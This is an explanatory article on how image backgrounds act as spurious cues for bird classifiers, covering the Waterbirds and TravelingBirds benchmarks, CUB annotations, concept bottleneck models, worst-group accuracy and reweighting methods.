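# Image backgrounds as spurious cues: Waterbirds, TravelingBirds and the robustness of concept-based classifiers

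## Why backgrounds mislead image classifiers, and what a concept-based classifier is

An image classifier is a program that takes in a picture and returns a label, such as the name of the bird in it. Developers build one by showing a neural network thousands of labelled photographs and adjusting it until its answers match the labels. The network can use anything in the picture that helps. If seabirds in the training photographs nearly always appear over water, and landbirds nearly always among trees or on grass, the network can get most answers right by recognising water. It may well then label a gull in a forest as a landbird, even though the gull looks the same as it did over the sea.

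This failure is common outside bird pictures too. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, describe classifiers that miss a cow on a beach, and one that reports a "herd of grazing sheep" on a green hillside with no animal on it. Larger datasets do not remove the problem, since real cows mostly stand on grass. The problem also persists in large vision-language models, which handle images and text together. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) sorts 124 misleading correlations for testing these models into categories, one of which is background context. For example, a model judges a person to be wet because there is a lake nearby.

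### Spurious correlation and background shift

In this literature, a spurious correlation usually means a link between an input feature and the label that holds in the training data but may not hold in use. Statisticians instead use the term for a non-causal link that arises by chance or through a third variable. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, reviewed 287 machine learning papers and found only 12 with a causal definition. Far more objected to a correlation because it would not generalise (126 papers) or because it was irrelevant to the task (104). Water is evidence that a bird is a seabird, and a birdwatcher would use it, so calling it spurious reflects a decision that the classifier should recognise the bird itself.

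Distribution shift is any difference between the distribution that produced the training data and the one that produces the test data. Background shift is a particular case, in which the objects stay the same and only the pairing of backgrounds with labels changes. A formal model in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) fits it well. Let $y$ be the true label and $b$ the label that the scene suggests ("seabird" for water). Let $x^c$ stand for the features of the bird and $x^s$ for those of the scene. Then

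$$P(x^c, x^s, y, b) = P(x^c \mid y)\, P(x^s \mid b)\, P(y, b).$$

The first two factors are the same in training and test: gulls look the same in both, and so does the sea. Only $P(y,b)$ changes. In training, $y$ and $b$ usually agree, but in the test they are independent, so the background no longer carries any information about the bird.

A network may classify a bird by its background even when the bird is clearly visible. Most developers use standard training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which looks for the model with the lowest average loss over all training examples. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024) point out in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* that this objective takes no account of which features are spurious. If the background predicts the label and is easier to learn than the bird, the network will rely on the background. Photographs that break the pattern are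 rare, so they add little to the average loss. Neural networks also tend to favour simple patterns over intricate ones, and a blue background is simpler than the shape of a beak.

The usual check on a trained model does not catch this. Developers split their photographs at random, train on one part and measure accuracy on the other, so birds and scenes are paired the same way in both. In a hypothetical dataset with equal numbers of seabirds and landbirds, nine in ten of each appear in their usual scene. A rule that uses only the scene scores 90% on the held-out photographs, and so does a rule that uses only the bird and mistakes one bird in ten. If the birds were placed on scenes at random, the scene rule would drop to 50%, while the bird rule would stay at 90%.

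Geirhos and colleagues produced the same effect with a toy dataset of stars and moons. In the training images, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons were in the other two corners. A small network did very well on new images with the same layout but fell to random guessing once the positions changed, because it had learned the shapes' locations rather than their appearance. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) reports a related result for practical systems, from medical imaging to language processing, in which models that performed equally well on held-out data behaved very differently once deployed.

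Telling the two rules apart requires test images that pair birds with backgrounds differently than the training images do. The Waterbirds and TravelingBirds datasets contain such images, made by pasting photographed birds onto chosen backgrounds.

### The CUB photographs

The birds in both benchmarks come from Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 (CUB). Wah, Branson and colleagues gathered 11,788 photographs of 200 species from Flickr and paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to filter and annotate them (*The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*). Most species have about 60 photographs. The standard split has 5,994 training images and 5,794 test images, according to TensorFlow's dataset catalogue.

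CUB has more annotation than an ordinary collection of labelled pictures. Each image has a box around the bird and keypoints giving the position and visibility of 15 body parts. It also has 312 yes-or-no attributes in 28 groups; belly colour, for instance, is a group with 15 options. Wah and colleagues took these attributes from an online tool for identifying birds, and most describe the colour, pattern or shape of a body part. CUB also includes segmentation masks, which mark the pixels that belong to the bird and which researchers need to cut the birds out and move them onto other backgrounds.

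The annotations are not equally reliable. Five workers located the parts in each image, and Wah and colleagues took the median position. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) report in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* that only one worker per image labelled the attributes, also giving a certainty score from 1 to 4. Caltech warns on the dataset's page that some CUB photographs also appear in ImageNet, the large image collection used to pretrain many networks. A network may therefore have already been trained on some of the test images. This is a bigger concern for absolute accuracy figures than for comparisons between models that start from the same pretrained network.

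### Concept bottleneck models

A black-box classifier goes straight from pixels to label. A concept bottleneck model (CBM) has to take a detour through concepts, meaning human-readable properties such as "black wing" or "hooked beak". The idea is older than deep learning's dominance, but Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, gave it its present form. The model has two parts:

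$$\hat{y} = f(g(x)).$$

The concept predictor $g$ turns the image $x$ into $k$ scores, one for each concept. The label predictor $f$ then predicts the label from those scores alone. In the bird model of Koh and colleagues, $g$ is an Inception-v3 network pretrained on ImageNet and $f$ is a single linear layer, so each species' score is a weighted sum of the concept scores. They built the model this way mainly so that people could inspect and correct it. For example, someone who sees that the model has got the wing colour wrong can enter the right value, and the species prediction updates. They call this an intervention. They also tested robustness to backgrounds, near the end of the paper.

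Training requires images that have both a label $y$ and a vector of concept labels $c$. Let $L_Y$ be the loss for a wrong label and $L_{C_j}$ the loss for a wrong value of concept $j$. Koh and colleagues compare three ways of fitting the two parts. In independent training, each part learns from the true annotations and neither sees the other:

$$\hat{f} = \arg\min_f \sum_i L_Y\big(f(c^{(i)}); y^{(i)}\big), \qquad \hat{g} = \arg\min_g \sum_{i,j} L_{C_j}\big(g_j(x^{(i)}); c_j^{(i)}\big).$$

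When the finished model runs on a new image, $\hat{f}$ must work with predicted concepts, although it learned from correct ones. Sequential training removes that mismatch. It fits $\hat{g}$ in the same way and then trains the label predictor on what $\hat{g}$ actually puts out:

$$\hat{f} = \arg\min_f \sum_i L_Y\big(f(\hat{g}(x^{(i)})); y^{(i)}\big).$$

Joint training fits both parts at once, on a weighted sum of the two losses:

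$$\hat{f}, \hat{g} = \arg\min_{f,g} \sum_i \Big[ L_Y\big(f(g(x^{(i)})); y^{(i)}\big) + \lambda \sum_j L_{C_j}\big(g_j(x^{(i)}); c_j^{(i)}\big) \Big].$$

The weight $\lambda$ sets how heavily training penalizes concept errors relative to label errors. As $\lambda$ goes to zero, the penalty on concept errors vanishes and the model becomes a black-box classifier with a layer of width $k$. As $\lambda$ grows large, joint training approaches sequential training. For CUB, Koh and colleagues chose $\lambda = 0.01$, which gave the best label accuracy among the settings that kept concept accuracy high.

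The choice of scheme affects what a concept score means. Joint training uses the label loss to train $g$, which can push the scores toward whatever helps predict the species. In a second task, grading arthritis from knee X-rays, Koh and colleagues trained a joint model with $\lambda = 0.01$ and found that replacing its predicted concepts with the true ones made the grades slightly worse. The scores had drifted from the concepts they were named after. Independent and sequential training do not use the label loss to train $g$.

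The bottleneck lowers accuracy on ordinary CUB photographs. Koh and colleagues' black-box model misclassifies 17.5% of test images, compared with 19.9% for the joint bottleneck model and about 24% for the other two bottleneck models. Individual concept predictions are wrong only about 3% of the time.

### From 312 attributes to 112 concepts

That 3% depends on how Koh and colleagues prepared the concept labels. The workers who filled in the attributes were not bird experts, and some attributes are hard to tell apart. One worker might call a species' belly red while another called it rufous, a reddish brown. Koh and colleagues therefore took a majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crow photographs have the attribute "black wing", every crow gets it. They then discarded any attribute present in fewer than 10 species after the vote. This left 112 concepts, and most later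 work on CUB uses the same set.

The resulting concept labels are class-level, so every image of a species has the same ones, whereas the original annotations were instance-level and could differ between photographs. Koh and colleagues consider this a fair approximation for birds, except when a species varies in appearance by sex or age, or when part of the bird is hidden. These exceptions are fairly common. Saralajew and colleagues compared the two sets of labels and found that they agreed on about 82% of image–concept pairs. Keeping only the annotations with the highest certainty raised agreement to just 84%, so careless annotation cannot explain all of the mismatch. The voted label often assigns a bird a leg colour or tail pattern that its photograph does not show.

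A model can thus score perfectly on class-level concepts without using any visual information from the wings or beak, if it can identify the species some other way and has learned which concepts go with that species. High concept accuracy on CUB is therefore weaker evidence than it appears that a model detects the concepts in the image.

### Other models with a readable middle layer

Several later designs still predict the label from concepts but change how each concept is represented. The concept embedding model (CEM) of Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, gives each concept a vector instead of a single score. From the image, the network computes one vector for "present", $\hat{c}_i^{+}$, one for "absent", $\hat{c}_i^{-}$, and a probability $\hat{p}_i$ that the concept is there. The label predictor receives the mixture $\hat{p}_i \hat{c}_i^{+}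 + (1-\hat{p}_i)\hat{c}_i^{-}$ for every concept. The vectors can carry information beyond the named concepts, which improves accuracy when the list of concepts is too short for the task. When this extra information is about the label, it is called leakage. Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, found that leakage stays in the vectors even after a person has corrected every concept, and that it can spoil the prediction on images unlike the training data.

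Text-concept models replace human annotators with a vision-language model such as CLIP, which maps images and phrases into a shared vector space. Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, turn a phrase such as "stripes" into a vector, score each image by how far its vector points in that direction, and fit a sparse linear label predictor on the scores. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes another method, which is to ask a vision-language model whether the concept is present in the image. The phrases may come from experts, but many developers get them by prompting a language model with the class names, as Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) explain in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*. Such a list can include scenery. Enouen and Galhotra (2025), in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*,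 give "beach" and "grass" as examples of concepts a user might want to remove from a bird classifier.

The concepts in prototype models have no names. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) demonstrated one such model, ProtoPNet, on CUB. ProtoPNet learns ten prototypes per species and ties each one to a patch of a training photograph. For a new image, the network divides its internal representation into a 7-by-7 grid, compares every cell with every prototype, and keeps each prototype's best match. A weighted sum of these similarities gives the score for each species. As an explanation, the user sees a pair of matching patches, such as the head in the new image and a similar head in a training photograph. Chen and colleagues trained on photographs cropped to the bird. In uncropped photographs, a patch of water can become a prototype as easily as a head can.

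The reason to expect these models to resist a change of background is clearest for the original CBM with CUB's attributes, because its label predictor receives values for 112 attributes of the bird and none for the scenery. But the concept predictor takes the whole photograph as input, and nothing in its training prevents it from raising the score for "hooked beak" when it detects waves. Experiments are therefore needed to show whether predicting through concepts reduces a classifier's reliance on the background and, if so, for which concepts, training schemes and kinds of shift.

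## How Waterbirds and TravelingBirds are built and scored

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) created Waterbirds to test a training method in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. The method was meant to train networks that do well on every group of images rather than only on average. A group is all the images that share one label and one background type, such as waterbirds on land. The researchers needed images with a known misleading feature and control over how often it misled, so they combined the CUB birds with scenes from Places, a large collection of photographs sorted by the kind of place they show.

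### Making the Waterbirds images

Sagawa and colleagues first reduced the 200 species to two classes. A bird is a waterbird if it belongs to one of 11 kinds of seabird, such as gulls, terns and albatrosses, or to one of six kinds of waterfowl, such as mallards and grebes. Every other bird is a landbird, including kingfishers, because the classes are based on names rather than habitat.

Next they cut each bird out of its photograph and pasted it onto a new scene. Let $x$ be the original photograph, $s$ the scene, and $m$ the segmentation mask, which is 1 on the bird's pixels and 0 everywhere else. The new image is

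$$x' = m \odot x + (1-m) \odot s,$$

where $\odot$ means multiplication pixel by pixel. The bird keeps its pose, colours and lighting, and everything around it comes from the scene. Water scenes come from two Places categories, ocean and natural lake. Land scenes come from bamboo forest and broadleaf forest.

Sagawa and colleagues kept CUB's official split into training and test photographs, and set aside a random fifth of the training photographs as a validation set, which developers use to choose settings such as the learning rate. This gives 4,795 training, 1,199 validation and 5,794 test images. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds have water backgrounds and 95% of landbirds have land backgrounds. In the validation and test sets, each class is split evenly between the two backgrounds, which removes the correlation between class and background.

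*ExMap* (2024) lists the size of each group in each part of the dataset. The table below adds each group's share of the training set and the accuracy of a hypothetical classifier that uses only the background.

| Group | Training images | Validation images | Share of training set | Accuracy of a background-only classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 467 | 73.0% | 100% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 466 | 3.8% | 0% |
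| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 133 | 1.2% | 0% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 133 | 22.0% | 100% |

Landbirds on water and waterbirds on land are the minority groups, in which the training correlation fails. Together they make up 240 of the training images, or one in twenty. Waterbirds on land are the rarest group because waterbirds are less than a quarter of the dataset.

The even split in the test set makes the rare groups large enough to measure. About 650 test images show a waterbird on land. If a model classifies 80% of them correctly, the standard error of that accuracy is about 1.6 percentage points. With the training proportions, there would be only about 65 such images, and the standard error would be about 5 points. Sagawa and colleagues had no way to do the same for the other two datasets in their paper, which contain celebrity faces and sentence pairs, because they could not produce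 more examples of the rare groups.

### Worst-group accuracy and the reweighted average

Papers that use Waterbirds usually report two numbers. Let $\text{acc}_g$ be the model's accuracy on the test images of group $g$, let $n_g$ be the number of training images in that group, and let $n = 4{,}795$. Then

$$\text{worst-group accuracy} = \min_g \text{acc}_g, \qquad \text{average accuracy} = \sum_g \frac{n_g}{n}\,\text{acc}_g.$$

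Worst-group accuracy is the model's accuracy on the group where it does worst. The model's expected accuracy on any mixture of the four groups is a weighted average of the four group accuracies, so it cannot be lower than the worst-group accuracy. This guarantee does not extend to images outside the four groups, such as a gull in a desert or on a rooftop.

Sagawa and colleagues weight each group's accuracy by its share of the training set to estimate how the model would do on data like its training data. A plain average over the evenly split test set would not show that. The weighting gives minority groups little influence on the average, so a model that gets every waterbird on land wrong loses only 1.2 points.

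The background-only classifier shows how far apart the numbers can be. It answers "waterbird" whenever it detects water and "landbird" otherwise, so it gets both majority groups right and both minority groups wrong. Its average accuracy is

$$\frac{3{,}498 + 1{,}057}{4{,}795} = 95.0\%.$$

Weighting all test images equally gives an accuracy of 50%, and the worst-group accuracy is 0%. All three figures describe the same classifier, which uses no information about birds. An average of 95% on Waterbirds is therefore no evidence that a model recognises birds, and a paper that reports an average needs to specify how it weighted the groups.

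A model can have low worst-group accuracy without relying on the background. A program that always answered "landbird" would score 0% on its worst group but 76.8% on average, because landbirds are more common. Comparing accuracy across all four groups helps distinguish the two problems. A model that relies on the background does badly on both minority groups, while a model biased toward the common class does badly on waterbirds on either background. A network trained on Waterbirds can have both faults, and both lower its accuracy on waterbirds on land.

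The masks also allow a more direct measurement. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) puts a new scene behind the same bird and counts how often the prediction changes. This flip rate isolates the effect of the background because nothing else in the picture changes, but few papers report it. If the new scene is equally likely to be land or water, the flip rate is 50% for the background-only classifier and zero for the always-landbird program. For a network with standard training, it was 13.1%.

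### TravelingBirds

Koh and colleagues made TravelingBirds for the robustness test in their paper on concept bottleneck models. They cut out and pasted the birds in the same way as Sagawa and colleagues, but kept all 200 species as separate classes and gave each species its own Places category, chosen at random. In the training set, for example, every black-billed cuckoo is on a forest path. For the test, Koh and colleagues shuffled the assignment so that each species had a different category, which put the cuckoos in coffee shops.

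As before, $y$ is the true species and $b$ is the species that the scene suggests. In training, $b = y$ for every image. In the test, $b = \pi(y)$, where $\pi$ is a permutation that maps no species to itself. A background-only classifier would be perfect on new images that kept the training assignment, but it would score 0% on the shuffled test because it would always predict the species that had that scene in training. Random guessing would score 0.5%. TravelingBirds is a harsher test than Waterbirds, where the background becomes useless in the test but not systematically wrong. Koh and colleagues call TravelingBirds the "more adversarial" of the two.

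They scored it by task error, the share of images given the wrong species. For the bottleneck models they also reported concept error, the share of individual concept predictions that are wrong. Concept error can be low even for a poor model because most attributes are absent from most species. Koh and colleagues put the ratio of present to absent labels at about one to nine, so a model that always predicted "absent" would be right most of the time. A rise of a few points in concept error can therefore mean that the model has lost much of its ability to detect the attributes that are present.

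Koh and colleagues reported errors only for the shuffled test, not for birds pasted onto the backgrounds their class had in training. This makes it hard to separate the effect of the new backgrounds from the effect of cutting and pasting. Subtracting the error on ordinary CUB photographs from the shuffled-test error gives a difference that includes both effects. Comparing two models on the shuffled test is safer because both are tested on the same images.

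| | Waterbirds | TravelingBirds |
|---|---|---|
| Classes | 2 (waterbird, landbird) | 200 species |
| Backgrounds | 2 types, from 4 Places categories | One Places category per species |
| Link between label and background in training | 95% | 100% |
| Training images that break the link | 240 of 4,795 | None |
| Backgrounds in the test | Half land, half water within each class | Every species on a different category than in training |
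| Usual scores | Worst-group accuracy and reweighted average | Task error and concept error |
| Background-only classifier on the test | 0% on the worst group, 50% overall | 0% |

The 95% and 100% in the table are not quite comparable, because a TravelingBirds background carries far more information about the label. Waterbirds has only two background types, so a landbird in training shares its type with thousands of other landbirds and with the few waterbirds that are on land. In TravelingBirds, a scene identifies a single species out of 200. The network can therefore use the scene to avoid the hardest part of the task, telling apart species that look alike. Two similar sparrows may differ by a streak on the breast, but one could be on a beach and the other in a library.

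### Why reweighting needs minority examples

Many of the methods tested on Waterbirds give the rare images more weight. The simplest draws training images from each group equally often, so each of the 56 waterbirds on land comes up about 62 times as often as each of the 3,498 landbirds on land. A network that relied on the scene alone would then get half of its training examples wrong, so it has to use other features to do better. Sagawa and colleagues' own method, group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), instead minimises the loss on whichever group currently has the highest loss.

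Makar, Packer and colleagues (2022), in *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels*, use a formula for the weights that makes the requirement explicit. An image with label $y$ and background $v$ gets the weight

$$u(y,v) = \frac{P(y)\,P(v)}{P(y,v)},$$

where the probabilities are those of the training set. After weighting, label and background behave as if they were independent. In Waterbirds, a waterbird on land gets a weight of about 14.7 and a waterbird on water about 0.27. For this to work, any label and any background that occur in training must also occur together, at least occasionally. Makar and colleagues state this as an assumption.

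TravelingBirds violates it almost everywhere. There are 200 × 200 = 40,000 ways to combine a species with a scene category, and the training set contains 200 of them. For the other 39,800, $P(y,v)$ is zero and there are no images to weight. The combinations that do occur all get roughly the same weight, so the weighted training set is practically identical to the original. Group DRO does not help either, because the only groups available are species on their own scenes, and a background-only classifier has a low loss on all of them.

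*Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) compares training on the full Waterbirds dataset with training on its majority groups alone. Without the 240 images outside those groups, the worst-group accuracy of group DRO fell from 82.2% to 27.6%.

Choosing a different method does not remove the difficulty, because the same training photographs can fit two meanings of the label. Suppose one person uses the label to name the bird and another uses it to name the scene. They disagree about a gull in a forest, so any answer from a two-class classifier is right for exactly one of them. *Peel, Don't Whack* proves, for a simple model with two features, that a classifier's accuracies under the two interpretations always add up to 100% on images where the features conflict. The proof also covers training data with exceptions, so exceptions alone do not settle which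 meaning is intended, and someone must still specify that the label refers to the bird.

In Waterbirds, group labels identify the few training images in which the background doesn't match the bird. Methods such as group DRO use these labels, so the dataset can measure how well a method exploits the exceptions. TravelingBirds has no such exceptions in training, so it tests what a classifier learns without them. A developer has fewer options here and can hide the background with masks, put the birds on other scenes during training, or supply additional labels that describe the bird, such as concept labels.

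### Versions with other correlations

Some papers use a version of Waterbirds in which every training waterbird is on water and every training landbird is on land. *AIM* (2025) tests models on such a version, Waterbirds-100%, as well as on Waterbirds-95% and TravelingBirds. *Automated Background Swapping* produces the same perfect correlation by deleting the minority groups from the standard training set, which leaves 4,555 images instead of 4,795.

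Makar and colleagues built a version of Waterbirds with only gulls and warblers, a 90% correlation between bird type and background, and 1% of the labels flipped at random. They tested each model on a series of test sets with different correlations, which shows how performance changes as the background becomes a less reliable cue.

These versions differ enough that worst-group accuracy on one is a poor guide to worst-group accuracy on another. A method may succeed at 95% because it finds the exceptions, which it can't do at 100% because there are none. It is not always obvious which version a paper uses. The official download has the correlation in its file name, which is "waterbird_complete95_forest2water2" according to *SwordBench* (2026). Sagawa and colleagues also released the script that makes the images, so anyone can choose other backgrounds or group sizes. Even with identical settings,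 newly generated copies may differ slightly from the official one because the random choices differ, as *Robust Machine Learning by Transforming and Augmenting Imperfect Training Data* (2023) notes of its own copy.

### Mislabelled birds

Some species labeled as waterbirds in Waterbirds are landbirds. *Peel, Don't Whack* explains that the script that assigns the classes looks for "tern" anywhere in a species' name, so it also matches "Western". As a result, the Western Meadowlark, a grassland bird, and the Western Wood-Pewee, a small flycatcher, are labeled as waterbirds. A species table in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Evidence Misgrounding in Multimodal Knowledge Editing* (2026) lists both as "water", along with the Eastern Towhee, whose name also contains "tern". The Green-tailed Towhee, a close relative, is correctly labeled as a landbird.

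*Peel, Don't Whack* also corrects the labels by matching whole words, which leaves 43 waterbird species and lowers the share of waterbird images from about 23% to 21.1%. The official download still has the old labels, and the paper uses it for its standard comparison, presumably to keep its results comparable with earlier ones.

The three mislabelled species, out of 46, matter more for worst-group accuracy than for the average because they make up roughly 7% of the test images labelled as waterbirds on land. A classifier that sorted every bird correctly would score about 93% on that group. A network can score higher by learning the three species as exceptions, since the training labels contain the same mistake. But most of these birds appear over water in training, so it is easier for the network to fit the wrong labels by using the water than by learning to recognise a pewee. The error may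 thus add to the reliance on backgrounds that Waterbirds is meant to measure. In any case, small differences between methods that score above 90% deserve little weight.

CUB's own species labels also contain mistakes. *Facing the Hard Problems in FGVC* (2020) introduces a corrected version, CUB++, which leaves out 119 images because the bird's true species was not among the 200. Most such errors do no harm in Waterbirds, because a gull labelled as another species of gull is still a waterbird. They matter more in TravelingBirds because the label also determines the background. A mislabelled training bird is therefore placed on the background for the wrong species, and that background is the only part of the picture that agrees with the label.

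### Unclear scenes and visible cut-outs

The background labels also contain errors. Makar and colleagues found many Places images that were hard to classify, such as "water" scenes with a small pond that mostly reflected the surrounding trees. They hand-picked 200 clear land scenes and 300 clear water scenes, then made thousands of variants by rotating the images, zooming and changing the brightness.

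An unclear scene weakens the correlation that a network can detect. A mallard in front of a tree-lined pond counts as a waterbird on water, but to the network it may look much like a waterbird on land. The standard training set may therefore contain more than 240 useful exceptions, and some test images labelled as exceptions may look much like typical ones. Both effects would make a model look more robust than it is. Makar and colleagues repeated their experiments with the unfiltered scenes, and their main conclusions largely held. However, when they trained on data with no correlation, the results varied more and their method lost its advantage.

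Cutting and pasting birds onto new backgrounds leaves visible flaws. The bird keeps the lighting of its original photograph, and a perched bird loses its branch and appears to hang in the air. If the mask is slightly too large, it includes a thin rim of the old background. A gull pasted onto a forest may then have a little of the original sea around it, which would still be a clue to its class. If the mask is too small, part of a beak or a leg may disappear, which matters for models that have to predict beak shape or leg colour. These faults occur in both training and test images, so they do not favour one pairing of birds and backgrounds over another. But the networks still learn from unrealistic images, so the results need checking on real photographs.

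Researchers who make new composites also have to watch for smaller differences. The official Waterbirds images keep the scenes' original proportions. *Peel, Don't Whack* used smaller copies of the Places images, squashed into a square, so the proportions of its new backgrounds are slightly different. A network could in principle react to that rather than to the change from land to water.

### Few exceptions in training, many in validation

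The training set has only 56 images of waterbirds on land, about one for each of the 46 species labelled as waterbirds, and some species may have none. Jo, Kim and Chae (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, argue that such a small group may not be representative, whereas group DRO assumes that it is. When they re-split the images so that the minority groups differed between training and test, existing robust methods did much worse. A good result on the standard split may therefore depend on which minority-group images happened to be in the training set.

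The validation set has the opposite problem, because it contains more exceptions than a developer would normally have. It has 133 waterbirds on land, more than twice as many as the training set, which is four times its size. Sagawa and colleagues note that a validation set would ordinarily be a random part of the training data and just as skewed. They balanced it to compare methods under stable settings, and expected tuning to be harder and noisier with a skewed set. The dataset's page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing datasets and models, includes the same warning. A random sample of 1,199 images with the training proportions would contain about 14 waterbirds on land, so a single image would change the accuracy on that group by about 7 percentage points.

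Much of the later work has used the balanced set in this way. *Sufficient Invariant Learning for Distribution Shift* (2022), for instance, follows earlier papers in keeping the model with the highest worst-group accuracy on it. This selection uses group labels and advance knowledge of the test proportions, even if training used neither. Some methods also train on the validation set. DFR, for example, refits the last layer of a trained network on equal numbers of validation images from each group, so in effect it learns from the set's exceptions.

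Worst-group accuracies from different papers are hard to compare without knowing whether each method used group labels to train or choose a model. *Peel, Don't Whack* marks every method that did and uses the final state of the network for the rest.

For ordinary CUB, Koh and colleagues chose their settings by accuracy on a random fifth of the training photographs, then retrained on all of them. With the same procedure on TravelingBirds, the validation images would have the training scenes, which would favor settings that make a network rely on the background. A model tuned this way would be at a disadvantage compared with one tuned on Waterbirds' balanced validation set, but the procedure is closer to what a developer would do without knowing that the backgrounds will change.

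## The argument that concepts should reduce reliance on background, and its conditions

Koh and colleagues give a short explanation of why a concept bottleneck should help when backgrounds change. Spelled out for TravelingBirds, it has five steps:

1. Many species share each concept. Crows, cormorants and several blackbirds all have black wings, for example.
2. In training, these species appear on different scenes. The examples of "black wing" therefore cover many scenes, while the examples of any one species cover only one.
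3. The background thus predicts a concept less well than it predicts the species, so a network that learns concepts has less to gain from using it.
4. The relation between concepts and species does not depend on the background. A black-billed cuckoo has the same attributes in a coffee shop as on a forest path.
5. A model that predicts the species from concepts should therefore make fewer errors after a background shift than a model that goes straight from pixels to species.

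The first two steps hold for the CUB concepts. Koh and colleagues kept only attributes that at least 10 species have, and each species has its own scene, so every concept appears on at least 10 scenes in training. They added this filter to remove rare attributes, but it also guarantees the sharing across scenes that the argument depends on. If the concepts were instead the 200 species names, such as "black-billed cuckoo", each would appear on a single scene, and the bottleneck model would effectively be a black-box classifier.

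### The scene still determines every concept in TravelingBirds

Step 3 is less secure. Let $s$ be the scene category of a training image and $\tau(s)$ the one species that appears on that scene. Class-level labels give all images of a species the same concept vector, $C(y)$. It follows from the construction that, in training,

$$c = C(y) = C(\tau(s)).$$

The scene determines the species, and the species determines all 112 concepts, so a network that recognised only the scene could predict every concept without error. Saralajew and colleagues point out that the species also determines the concepts in ordinary CUB. TravelingBirds adds the link from scene to species.

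The background therefore carries complete information about the concepts, just as it does about the species. What sharing weakens is the link between a concept and any single scene. Suppose that $m$ of the 200 species have a concept, and that all species have equally many images. The correlation between having the concept and appearing on the scene of one of those species is

$$\sqrt{\frac{200-m}{199\,m}}.$$

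The correlation is 1 for a label that belongs to one species ($m = 1$), 0.31 for a concept that 10 species share, and 0.21 for one that 20 species share. Twenty is typical, since about one concept label in ten is positive. A network has to learn about 20 unrelated scenes, such as beaches, libraries and forest paths, to predict such a concept from the background, but it can learn a single visual feature, such as a dark wing, to predict it from the bird.

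On the shuffled test, a model whose concept predictor had learned the lists would get every species wrong, just as a background-only classifier does, but its concept error would be much lower than its species error. If 20 species share a concept, two different random species differ on it about 18% of the time, so about 82% of the concept values would still be right.

The concept labels also add no information about an individual training image beyond its species, because the species label determines all 112 of them. They add only a table of 200 species by 112 attributes, which shows which species resemble each other and in what respect.

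Koh and colleagues found that bottleneck models misclassified about 48–50% of birds on the shuffled test, compared with 63% for the black-box model. Missing information about the background cannot explain this difference. The likely explanation is that one visual feature is easier for a network to learn than a long list of scenes. This is inferred from the dataset's construction, and there is reason to doubt it because all 112 concepts use the same network, which would have to learn the 200 scenes only once. Each concept's list would then be a simple sum over existing scene detectors.

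Developers could test the inference with a control experiment that replaces the attribute table with a random one in which each made-up attribute still belongs to 20 species. These attributes would be spread over as many scenes as the real ones, but none would correspond to a single feature of a bird. If the bottleneck model kept its advantage, the sharing of attributes among species would alone explain it. If the advantage disappeared, the visual simplicity of real attributes would matter too.

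### How far sharing dilutes the correlation in Waterbirds

In Waterbirds the background does not determine the concepts, so the dilution can be worked out from the group sizes. Take a concept that 90% of waterbirds and 5% of landbirds have, and assume that within each class it is equally common on both backgrounds. Its expected number of training examples on water is

$$0.90 \times 1{,}057 + 0.05 \times 184 = 960.5,$$

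and on land it is

$$0.90 \times 56 + 0.05 \times 3{,}498 = 225.3.$$

About 81% of the examples are therefore on water, compared with 95% of waterbirds and 26% of all training images. The next table shows the same calculation for other concepts.

| Waterbirds with the concept | Landbirds with the concept | Share of the concept's examples on water |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 95% |
| 90% | 5% | 81% |
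| 90% | 20% | 57% |
| 90% | 50% | 37% |
| Same share as landbirds | Same share as waterbirds | 26% |

The first row is a concept that coincides with the label, and sharing does not dilute it at all. In the last row the concept is unrelated to the background, but it is also useless for telling the classes apart. This is no accident of the chosen numbers. Under the same assumption, every concept satisfies

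$$P(\text{water} \mid \text{concept}) \approx 0.05 + 0.90 \times P(\text{waterbird} \mid \text{concept}).$$

The better a concept indicates a waterbird, the more often it appears on water, so no single concept can be both a strong clue to the class and free of the background correlation. For the concept in the second row, a rule that answers "present" on water and "absent" on land is right for about 89% of training images, while predicting the class from the background is right for 95%. The background is therefore less useful to the network for predicting this concept than for predicting the class, but it is still very useful.

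Combining many weak concepts does not remove the problem either. Suppose that a water background slightly raises the scores of all concepts typical of waterbirds and slightly lowers those typical of landbirds. A linear label predictor gives the waterbird concepts positive weights and the landbird concepts negative weights, so every shift pushes the prediction toward "waterbird". These errors add up because they have a common cause, whereas independent errors would partly cancel. If the background accounts for a tenth of the difference between the classes in each score, it also accounts for a tenth of the difference in the weighted sum.

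The argument should be stronger for TravelingBirds than for Waterbirds. TravelingBirds has 200 species, and the label predictor identifies each by its combination of attributes, so a concept can appear in many scenes and still help. Because Waterbirds has only two classes and two backgrounds, a concept that helps separate the classes also tends to correlate with the background.

### When the relation between concepts and labels stays fixed

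Step 4 is true of the annotated concepts, because class-level labels give each species one concept vector whatever the background. But at test time the label predictor receives predicted concepts, and their relation to the species can change with the background. If the score for "hooked beak" depends partly on the scene, the same species gets a different score against a coffee shop background.

The label predictor can learn to use traces of the scene in the concept scores only if it is trained on those scores, as it is in sequential and joint training but not in independent training. A score that is slightly higher on forest paths can then become evidence for the cuckoo.

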